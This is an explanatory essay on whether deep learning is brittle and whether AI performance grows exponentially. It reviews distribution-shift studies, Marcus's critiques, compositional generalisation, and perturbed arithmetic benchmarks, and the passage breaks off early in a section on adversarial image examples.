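# Is deep learning brittle, and do its performance gains keep compounding?

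## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Deep learning is a way of making software that learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules. A large network of simple arithmetic units adjusts itself until its answers match the examples. Critics have long complained that these networks are brittle, meaning that they do well on material like their training data and fail on material unlike it, and that their quick early gains, mostly on narrow tasks, must slow down. The psychologist Gary Marcus made both complaints in *Deep Learning* (2018) and thought the field "may well be approaching a wall". The opposing view is that performance keeps improving by a regular multiple each year. Stated this loosely, neither view can be refuted, because critics can always find a test that a network fails and their opponents can always find some quantity that is rising fast.

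The modern period of deep learning began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set a record on ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their network had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from roughly a million images. Within five years deep learning had also produced the best results in speech recognition and translation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, most leading systems now use the transformer, a later network design that learns which parts of an input matter most for understanding the rest. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The language models of 2026 write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

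### How a network learns, and what a test score promises

A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. An input such as a photograph enters as numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each layer of units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines them and passes the results on. These weights are the network's parameters, and they start out random, so the network's first answers are random too.

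Training corrects them. Each training example pairs an input x with the right answer y, and the loss is a number that says how wrong the network is, averaged over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, f(x; θ) for the network's answer and ℓ for the penalty on a single answer. Back-propagation computes how much a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and this process repeats many times.

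A low training loss proves little by itself, because a large enough network can memorise its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, illustrates this with addition on a clock face. A network trained on a random part of the table of sums can store those entries one by one or find the rule, and its training loss may be the same either way. The difference shows only on sums the network has not seen, so developers use a held-out test set of examples that come from the same source as the training data but play no part in training.

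The range and mix of examples a network learned from is its training distribution, P. A held-out score estimates performance only on P, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. The distribution the network meets in use is Q. Zhao writes the loss on Q as the loss on P, which the held-out test measures, plus an extra term for the change from P to Q. That extra term has no limit without some assumption about how Q relates to P.

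A toy case adapted from Zhao shows that the term can be very large. Suppose one cue always predicts the right answer, while another is easier to learn but agrees with the answer in only 95% of the training examples. A network that relies on the easier cue scores 95% on both the training set and the held-out set, because the cue works equally well in both. On data from a source where that cue agrees with the answer only 10% of the time, the network's score falls to 10%.

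In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment on more than 100 real programs. The programs were built for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a program marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The researchers wrote new questions by nearly the same procedure and scored the answers on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the accepted answer. The original test scores were a good guide to performance on new Wikipedia passages but a poor guide to performance on Amazon product reviews. Scores changed by 1.5 points on average on the new Wikipedia passages, but fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

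Researchers often describe such failures in terms of interpolation, which means answering between known examples, and extrapolation, which means answering beyond the region they cover. The usual formal boundary of this region is the convex hull, which for points on a flat sheet is the shape a rubber band makes when it closes around them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this boundary is nearly useless for data with many dimensions, meaning many numbers per example. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is some 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions, and an ImageNet picture has 150,528 dimensions. By this definition, networks extrapolate on practically every new input,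 including those they get right.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the test should be applied in the network's last hidden layer, its final internal description of an input. Most test examples lay inside the hull there, but closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside or outside the hull. It is therefore more sensible to treat interpolation and extrapolation as a matter of how near an input is to known examples. Since nearness depends on how a given network describes its inputs, a charge of brittleness is clearer if it names the change that caused the failure.

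### Language models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a network that works with text. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, refine the model. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from checking whether the answer is correct. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers.

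An agent is a model that acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as the software around the model that assembles what it sees at each turn, carries out the action it chooses, and decides when to stop. They ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and how well it suited the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. That share may differ for the largest models, since these five were fairly small ones that anyone can download. One of them, Gemma4-26B, answered 49% of questions about long patient histories under a harness called ZeroClaw and 77% under Codex. A difference between last year's score and this year's may therefore come from the harness rather than the network.

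Narrow ability is skill at one kind of task with a fixed form of question and answer, such as sorting photographs into a thousand categories. General ability is skill across many unlike tasks, without a new network for each. We can test for it by counting how many kinds of task a single model can do to a set standard, including kinds its developers did not prepare it for. A model can do many of them to that standard and still be uneven, or "jagged" in the Safety Report's word, doing hard things well and some easy things badly.

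### Measuring brittleness

Everyone does worse on a harder test. For brittleness to be a fault of networks in particular, a network has to lose more than people lose from the same change:

excess drop = (model's score before − after) − (people's score before − after)

Miller and colleagues measured how far scores dropped for both people and programs. After practising on 500 examples, members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each source. Their scores fell by 0.1 points on the newspaper articles, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The programs' excess drops, beyond the human ones, were 3.7, 11.1 and 14.4 points. Those programs date from 2020 and earlier, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models.

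A test of brittleness should measure how much accuracy people lose, as well as how much models lose. Sometimes people lose almost none. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) assumes this for photographs that people had reviewed closely, and cites an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and a later replica, ImageNetV2. In reasoning, people can lose much more. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. Nearly everybody sees that if soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, people often miss that it keeps cooling. People were right 88% of the time in scenarios where an action had its usual effect, but 70% of the time after a small edit removed that effect. Many of the models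 made errors on the same items, though two of the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, above the human average of 71%. A researcher who tested only the models could have reported the errors as a defect specific to machines.

The changed test must also be fair. Networks score roughly 6 to 14% lower on *ImageNetV2* than on the original ImageNet. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes most of this drop, which had usually been read as poor generalisation, to the old scoring rule. It rescored 315 networks, giving credit for any correct label when a picture shows several things. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests whether language models can still judge grammar when sentences contain rare words, found a smaller problem of the same kind. On the kinds of sentence where models got worse, accuracy fell by 6.7 points between common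 and very rare words, but by 4.2 points once the researchers removed items that human judges had not supported. Bad questions therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent weakness.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much recent commercial models' scores fell when questions from six multiple-choice tests were altered without changing the answers. The alterations were typing errors, stray characters, irrelevant context and paraphrase. With the most damaging alteration of each type, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 percentage points on average, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.1. Typing errors and similar word-level damage did the most harm, lowering the two models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. These are real losses from changes that look trivial, but the figures cover only models, and people misread garbled questions too. The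 figures are therefore upper limits on the excess drop, unless people do better on the altered text.

### Kinds of growth

The argument about progress depends on which curve it follows. Additive growth adds the same amount at every step, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time stays constant. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor also changes the other by a fixed factor. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* explains that an S-curve, or logistic curve, looks close to exponential early on, slows to linear growth around its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. The invented numbers below all start at 1.

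| Step | Additive (+10 per step) | Power law (step squared) | Exponential (×2 per step) | S-curve (ceiling of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 71 | 64 | 128 | 56 |
| 16 | 151 | 256 | 32,768 | 99.7 |

At step 2 the exponential is well below the additive column. At step 4 it differs from the S-curve by half a point, which ordinary measurement error would hide, but by step 16 it is more than 300 times as large.

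A well-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by the evaluation group METR. It is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of these horizons and finds a roughly straight line, as exponential growth would produce. The early part of an S-curve would look straight as well, so the line alone doesn't show whether growth will level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and forecasts a plateau. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds that exponential growth does end, but not necessarily at the time someone fits a curve to it.

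### Four things that might compound

People who say that "AI" is growing exponentially may mean any of four quantities. The simplest is inputs, which include money, data and above all compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Compute has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

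Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given performance. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses three times as much physical compute as a year ago, and better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute has grown sixfold.

Measured ability is what tests record, and it need not grow as fast as effective compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds five points to a test score. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, which is exponential growth, the score rises linearly, by five points a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or something in between.

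Most measures of ability also have no natural zero. A model that scores 40% is not obviously twice as capable as one that scores 20%, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a doubling time of seven months to mean that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and extrapolates to a system about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. Doubling every seven months does give a factor of 3.3 over twelve months, but the doubling in the Safety Report concerns the complexity of the software tasks in a set of benchmarks. Task length in hours has a true zero and can double, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a system to be 5,000 times as capable.

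Usefulness is what people get out of a system in their work, and it can lag far behind test results. The Safety Report calls this the evaluation gap. Alongside the seven-month doubling, it cites studies from before December 2025 in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, a useful but modest single gain compared with repeated doublings.

### The claims in a form that could fail

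The brittleness claim is that when inputs change in a stated way that leaves the right answer clear to competent people, leading models' performance drops markedly more than people's does, and that this excess drop persists from one generation of models to the next. Evidence refutes the claim if the excess drop is close to zero, or shrinks steadily towards zero, over a range of changes that the testers picked in advance. A single blunder or robust result is not enough to establish or refute it.

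Testing the compounding claim requires a named quantity, a scale on which ratios are meaningful, and a period. The claim is that the quantity grows by about the same percentage each year of that period, and it fails if the doubling time keeps lengthening by more than the measurement error. Anyone predicting a slowdown must also name a quantity and a date, and is wrong if the doubling time has not lengthened by then. Scores that flatten just below 100% support neither side, because the test can no longer show whether the models are improving.

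Both claims could turn out to be true. A model's time horizon might double on schedule while typing errors still hurt its performance more than they hurt a person's.

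## Whether networks learn rules or only fill in between examples

An excess drop shows that a network has failed, but not why. Marcus thought most failures happened because networks fill in answers between the examples they have seen instead of learning the rules behind them. If he was right, larger models trained on more data would still fail outside the range of that data.

His 2018 paper lists ten concerns. Deep learning needed too much data, he wrote, and what a network learned on one task transferred poorly to another. It had no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a clause, and it struggled to infer anything a text left unstated. Its workings were opaque. It was hard to combine with existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, and it could not tell causes from correlations. It also assumed a stable world, gave answers that nobody could fully trust, and was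 a poor foundation for dependable engineering.

Marcus argued that many of these problems, including networks' need for large amounts of data and the ease of fooling them, were extensions of the problem of generalising outside the "training space", the cloud of points around the training examples. People seem to do this easily. If a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a reader can say at once whether she has any schmisters, without thousands of labelled examples. In an earlier experiment, Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants pick up abstract, language-like rules in two minutes.

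### A network that answers 14 for 15

The clearest case for this view is an experiment Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, so given 12, the correct output was 12. The inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit per digit. The number 7, for instance, switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers, then tested them on both odd and even numbers. They copied the numbers they had seen and some even numbers they had not, but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. Adding hidden units or layers did not help, and neither did training the networks beforehand on odd numbers in a different context.

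The cause is in the training rule. An even number always ends in 0 in binary, so the right answer for the last output unit was 0 in every training example. Suppose that unit computes

o = σ(w₁h₁ + … + w_k h_k + b)

where h₁ to h_k are the values of the hidden units, the w's and b are adjustable, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a common choice of loss, a step of gradient descent changes b by

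Δb = −η(o − t)

where t is the right answer and η is the step size. Because t is always 0 and o is always above 0, every step lowers b and none raises it. The weights change by the same amount multiplied by the hidden unit's value, so they too push the output towards 0. The input side has a similar problem. The correction to a connection is proportional to the value coming through it, and the last input digit was 0 in every example, so the connections leading out of it never moved from their random starting values. When 15 arrives as 1111, the first three output units copy their digits and the last one stays off, which gives 1110, or 14.

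*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020) recounts the general form of the argument, that output units learn independently of one another, so training three units to copy their inputs does not help a fourth learn to do the same. Tsimenidis draws a much stronger conclusion, that networks' failure at extrapolation is "absolute".

The experiment doesn't support that. Two rules fit the even numbers perfectly: "copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". No amount of training on even numbers can tell them apart. People assume the first rule and Marcus's networks settled on the second, so what he found was a built-in preference, and a designer can change it. If a single pair of adjustable numbers, w and b, serves every position,

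oᵢ = σ(w xᵢ + b)

then learning to copy the first three digits is also learning to copy the fourth, and the network gets 15 right without having seen an odd number.

Convolution, the standard design for image networks, shares weights in this way. It slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a network that has learned to detect a circle in the top left can also detect one in the bottom right. Marcus accepted that convolution solves this kind of problem but objected that it handles only changes of position. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position in a text, and their attention step can copy an item from one place to another, which removes the obstacle in the copying experiment. But a transformer also receives a signal that marks each position, so it can still learn patterns that hold only at some positions.

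The copying experiment also supports Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun's reply to claims like Marcus's about extrapolation. They argue that practically every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Four binary digits are the coordinates of a corner of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies between other corners. The numbers 6 and 14 are therefore outside the hull of the training numbers 2, 4, 8 and 12, yet Marcus lists both as numbers the network copied correctly. The number 15 differed because one of its digits had never varied in training. This supports a narrower form of Marcus's claim, that training gives a network no basis for responding correctly to a feature that never varied, unless the network's design carries over what it learned elsewhere.

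### New combinations of familiar parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related complaint about networks. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the mind builds both from the same parts by the same rule. A network that stores associations is not guaranteed to have this ability. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts their conclusion that the only worthwhile role for networks was as machinery for running a system of symbols. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that intuition is a separate mental process from applying explicit rules, and that networks describe intuition at a level below words and concepts.

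Researchers now call the disputed ability compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts by applying the rule that joins them. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test of it called SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with actions, so that "walk twice" is paired with two walking actions. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time, and divided the commands between training and test in several ways. With a random split, the best networks scored above 99%. In another split, "jump" appeared only on its own in training and in combinations such as "jump twice" in the test, and the best score was about 1%. When the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%. Marcus took this as confirmation of Fodor and Pylyshyn, and quoted the verdict that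 such networks "fail spectacularly" when a task requires systematic composition. The "jump" result resembles that of the copying experiment, since the networks had practised "twice" with other verbs but did not learn to apply it to "jump".

Robin Jia and Percy Liang reported a different kind of failure the same year. They tested programs built for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset by adding a misleading sentence to each passage. One passage about the Super Bowl identified the quarterback as John Elway, and the added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen programs, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Such sentences can mislead a program that looks for words resembling the question, though they give little trouble to a reader who follows who did what.

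In 2023 Lake and Baroni answered their own challenge in *Nature*. They trained a transformer on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. In every episode the network saw a few nonsense words with their meanings and had to interpret a new combination of them. Only the method of combining words stayed the same from one episode to the next, so memorising their meanings was useless. This training is a form of meta-learning, or "learning to learn". Afterwards the network did about as well as human volunteers on the same kind of task, and it nearly solved the "jump" test. It still failed when the output had to be longer than anything it had practised.

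This is strong evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that networks need a symbol system to be systematic. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, because the training episodes had already given the network practice at combining words in new ways. Language models don't get this special training, and ordinary text may or may not provide the same practice.

### Why a model might fail an altered question

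To test whether a network has learned a rule or only fills in between examples, researchers usually alter questions it answers correctly and see whether its score falls. A lower score has at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the model learned no rule, only a pattern of wording or numbers that worked for the original problem, so it has no procedure to apply to the variant. If so, help with individual steps should make little difference.

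A model may instead have a suitable procedure but apply it unreliably. If so, its accuracy should drop more on problems with more steps, its mistakes should look like slips, and aids such as listing the quantities first should reduce them.

The test may also be flawed. The altered questions may be harder, ambiguous or impossible to answer, or the answer key may be wrong. If so, people should also score lower on them, or the network's score should drop less once someone corrects the test.

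Critics of language models have usually argued for the first of these. The evidence since 2024 fits the other two better, though not in every case.

### Arithmetic problems with new names, numbers and clauses

The best-known test is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems. The researchers turned 100 of these into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Scores fell on the new variants, and the researchers concluded that the 25 models they tested were matching patterns rather than reasoning. In a harder version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. For example, a question about selling eggs might mention that five of the eggs were smaller than usual.

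Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the names-and-numbers part on 20 of the original language models. Fifty variants of one question are not independent tests, so they used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models then showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not grow significantly. Accounting for number size removed the effect in four of those eight.

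The remaining failures had different causes. The drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic directly, which suggests its arithmetic was weak. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, so it had probably been mixing up what each number referred to. For only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. These results weaken the original conclusion but don't reverse it. There were only 100 original questions, so a real drop of a few points can easily miss statistical significance, and all 20 models were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

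The measured drop in accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers select the variants, so a single figure means little without the selection rule. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested 14 models on rewritten GSM8K problems, using increasingly strict filters to choose which rewrites to keep. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% with no filter and by 14.0% with the strictest, while GPT-4.1's fell by 2.8% and 12.2%. All 14 models showed a significant drop under the strictest filter, so the effect isn't confined to small models.

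The irrelevant clause has held up better as a test. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their version, so Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt it in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* and added controls. One control inserted neutral words without digits, another used the distracting clause's numbers in a harmless description, and a third added a clause that did require one more step. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

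| Version of the question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers only | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral clause without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral clause with the distractor's numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Clause that requires one more step | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| Irrelevant clause that looks relevant | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length barely reduced performance. A stray number caused less than a third of the drop in either model, and the rest came from a clause that appeared to matter. Both models had more trouble ignoring a useless clause than carrying out an additional step.

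Qu and Gomes then looked for where the failure occurs inside Llama. They took a question that the model got wrong because of the distractor and replaced the model's internal values at one layer with those from the harmless version of the question. This fully restored the correct answer at layers up to 22 of 80, but had almost no effect by layer 36. On ordinary problems, the model determines which operations to perform between these layers, after it has set aside names and story details and before it fills in the numbers. Qu and Gomes identified 297 attention heads in this range, which move information between positions in the text. Switching them off cut accuracy on problems the model normally solves from 100% to 2%, while switching off 297 random heads elsewhere left it at 98%.

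The most telling result came from strengthening some of those heads, which were counteracting the distractor too weakly. When the researchers doubled the output of these 134 heads, the model correctly answered 51% of the questions it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled a similar number of random heads. The change would have helped little if the model had no procedure for the problem, so the result fits a model that forms a plan but lets an irrelevant clause corrupt it. However, Qu and Gomes did not give the questions to people, so we don't know how much of the model's loss exceeds the drop people would show.

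The results are more mixed when only the numbers change and the new ones are kept small. For *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) built a program that extracts the formula behind a word problem, picks new values and recalculates the answer. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. The researchers used GSM8K and two collections of shorter problems, MAWPS and MultiArith.

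| Problems | Gemma4 (31B) | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-OSS (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, original | 81.4% | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K, new numbers | 74.2% | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| MAWPS, original | 94.5% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| MAWPS, new numbers | 98.2% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| MultiArith, original | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| MultiArith, new numbers | 98.4% | 98.2% | 100% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. These figures are too high because they are measured from a baseline of 100%. The altered set contains only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, and the other two models had not solved all of those. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it can have solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Unless the problems that passed the researchers' checks were unusually easy for Gemma4,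 its real drop is about 12 points or less. The same calculation gives about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1. Even GPT-OSS's figure may be too high, since it probably solved some of the original problems by luck and might have failed them on a second try.

The selection also explains why every score on MAWPS and MultiArith went up. Problems that GPT-OSS can solve are easier than average, so removing the others raises every model's score. On GSM8K the scores fell despite this advantage, though the models may not account for all of the drop. GSM8K problems are longer and more varied, and only 39% of them passed the automatic checks, compared with more than 90% in the other two collections. Some faulty questions may have slipped through, and the researchers note that cut-off or badly formatted answers could also count as errors. New numbers no longer seem to cause much trouble, at least on short problems.

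### Slips, and rules made of pieces

Adding steps to a problem is a fairly direct way to tell whether a model lacks a rule or applies it unreliably. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) took 50 GSM8K problems that end in a long addition and added one to six clauses, each with another amount to add. All ten open models they tested got worse as the number of clauses grew.

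Many of the mistakes were plainly slips. One model wrote that 4+3+2+1+5+3+4+6 makes 32, when it makes 28. Another listed nine amounts correctly, two of them 48, and then added 48 three times. Both used the right method, which was to add everything up, but made an error in the addition. The test also gets harder in ways besides length. In one problem about flocks of sheep, each new owner has several times as many as the next. The original answer is 260, while the answer to the version with six more clauses is 327,720, and people would make more mistakes on that version too.

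Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to add four numbers below 1,000, to see how such errors arise. People start from the units, because each carry moves to the left. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, because the leading digits of the inputs give a rough idea of the sum's leading digit, whereas no single input digit gives any information about the sum's lower digits. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit with a random one in the training data, accuracy on the lower digits stayed at about chance level.

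In a sorting task, networks learned several partial skills at the same time and sometimes mixed them up. Given 6589 and 6682 among the numbers to sort, a network might return 6582 and 6689, with the last digits swapped. Similar mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when two comparisons between digits pointed in opposite directions, and in 3.6% when they agreed. The networks sorted more than 98% of ordinary test examples correctly.

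So a network can fall between having a rule and having none. It can combine partial skills that it learned separately into something that behaves like the rule on almost every input but fails when an unusual input makes those skills conflict. Such a failure is much closer to Marcus's picture than a simple slip would be, though these were tiny networks, and similar errors in a large language model don't prove a similar mechanism.

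Letting a model run code can prevent arithmetic slips, but it doesn't correct a misread question. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) compared several methods on *GSM-Symbolic* and found that the simplest, in which a model writes a single program and the computer runs it, was the least robust. The model already did grade-school arithmetic reliably in words. When it misread a problem, the computer ran the wrong program, whereas reasoning in words sometimes recovered from the mistake. That model's weak point was interpreting the question, which is also where Qu and Gomes found that an irrelevant clause does its harm.

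### Puzzles with very long answers

The argument intensified in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

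"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, to versions that answer directly. The direct versions did better on simple puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both failed almost completely on puzzles beyond a certain size, however much computation they had.

Part of this was a flaw in the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored every answer as a failure, even though the best possible response was to say that the puzzle was impossible. Those scores are not evidence about reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested the same two puzzles, also found that some of the original versions were unsolvable.

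The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but the minimum number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. With N disks, it is 2ᴺ − 1. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares this growth with that of other puzzles. Moving N blocks between stacks takes a number of moves roughly proportional to N, and a checkers puzzle takes (N+1)² − 1. At N = 10, the checkers puzzle takes 120 moves and the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023, so puzzles with the same N can have solutions of very different lengths.

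Length alone can produce what looks like a collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing T moves is

P = p^T

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of success is 88% with seven disks (127 moves), 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve (4,095 moves). The model applies the procedure equally reliably in each case, and only the number of moves changes. A person writing out 4,095 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too. The *Comment* criticises the formula as pessimistic because it assumes that errors are never noticed and fixed.

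Some replies made the simpler claim that the models had run out of room to write their answers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this with a limit of 30,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit cut off no answers in its Tower of Hanoi runs, so lack of room was not the main cause of failure there.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* recounts Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models wrote much less once the puzzles went beyond what they could solve. This is harder to explain as steady execution with occasional slips, because a model carrying out a known procedure would write more as the stack of disks grew. The models may have stopped early because the full answer ran to thousands of lines. That is a real limitation for anyone who needs the full answer, but it falls well short of showing that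 the models lack the rule. Asking for a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks would be a more direct test of whether a model has learned the rule than asking for every move.

### Old failures that newer models avoid

Several of the failures in this debate have faded. In 2017, Jia and Liang's distractors halved the scores of the programs of the time. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 seed problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 altered ones, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change. A model "collapses" at the level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original problems. The stronger models among the four tested performed well despite paraphrasing, typing errors and changes of format. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, collapsed when the problems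 included irrelevant or padded context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, handled the same material well.

Models can also recover from errors planted in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partial solutions with altered steps. In two sets of comparisons, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 changed by no more than one percentage point and stayed at 98% or above. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell four points in one set. When given a solution with an arithmetic error, Gemini 3 Flash first proposed to review it and correct any mistakes, then reached the right answer without naming the error. A system that only continued familiar patterns would probably carry the error forward.

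These models are from 2025, and none of the studies here covers the leading models of late 2026. The large drops come mostly from smaller or older systems, so they are poor guides to how the best current models perform. The near-zero drops are more informative because they show that some of these weaknesses had already disappeared a year ago.

Two weaknesses persisted in all four models that Golsefid tested, including o4-mini, a reasoning model. The first was conflicting instructions, such as an added line saying to disregard the problem or use the wrong operation. A model that follows such a line may be able to do the arithmetic but have picked the wrong instruction, so this failure is weak evidence about whether it has learned the rules. The second was impossible premises. The models usually detected when a problem left out essential information, but when it described something that could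 not happen, they tended to calculate an answer anyway. They carried out the usual procedure where it did not apply, which is nearly the opposite of lacking a rule. Many people made the same kind of mistake on Studdiford and Lupyan's question about the soup that is no longer on the stove. Without human scores on the same problems, the models' failure can't yet count as an excess drop.

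## Altered images, misleading cues and changed conditions

Altered word problems often confuse people as well as models, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's drop is excess. Pictures and games are usually easier to judge. People still recognize a school bus when some of its pixels are slightly brighter, so if a network calls it an ostrich, practically the whole error counts as an excess drop. Networks may make such errors because someone altered the input on purpose, because the training data contained a misleading cue, or because the world looks different from the training photographs.

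### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that these are easy to make for deep networks. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network give the picture that label. The search succeeded for every picture they tried. They got the ImageNet network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton to label a whole set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Pixel values typically changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

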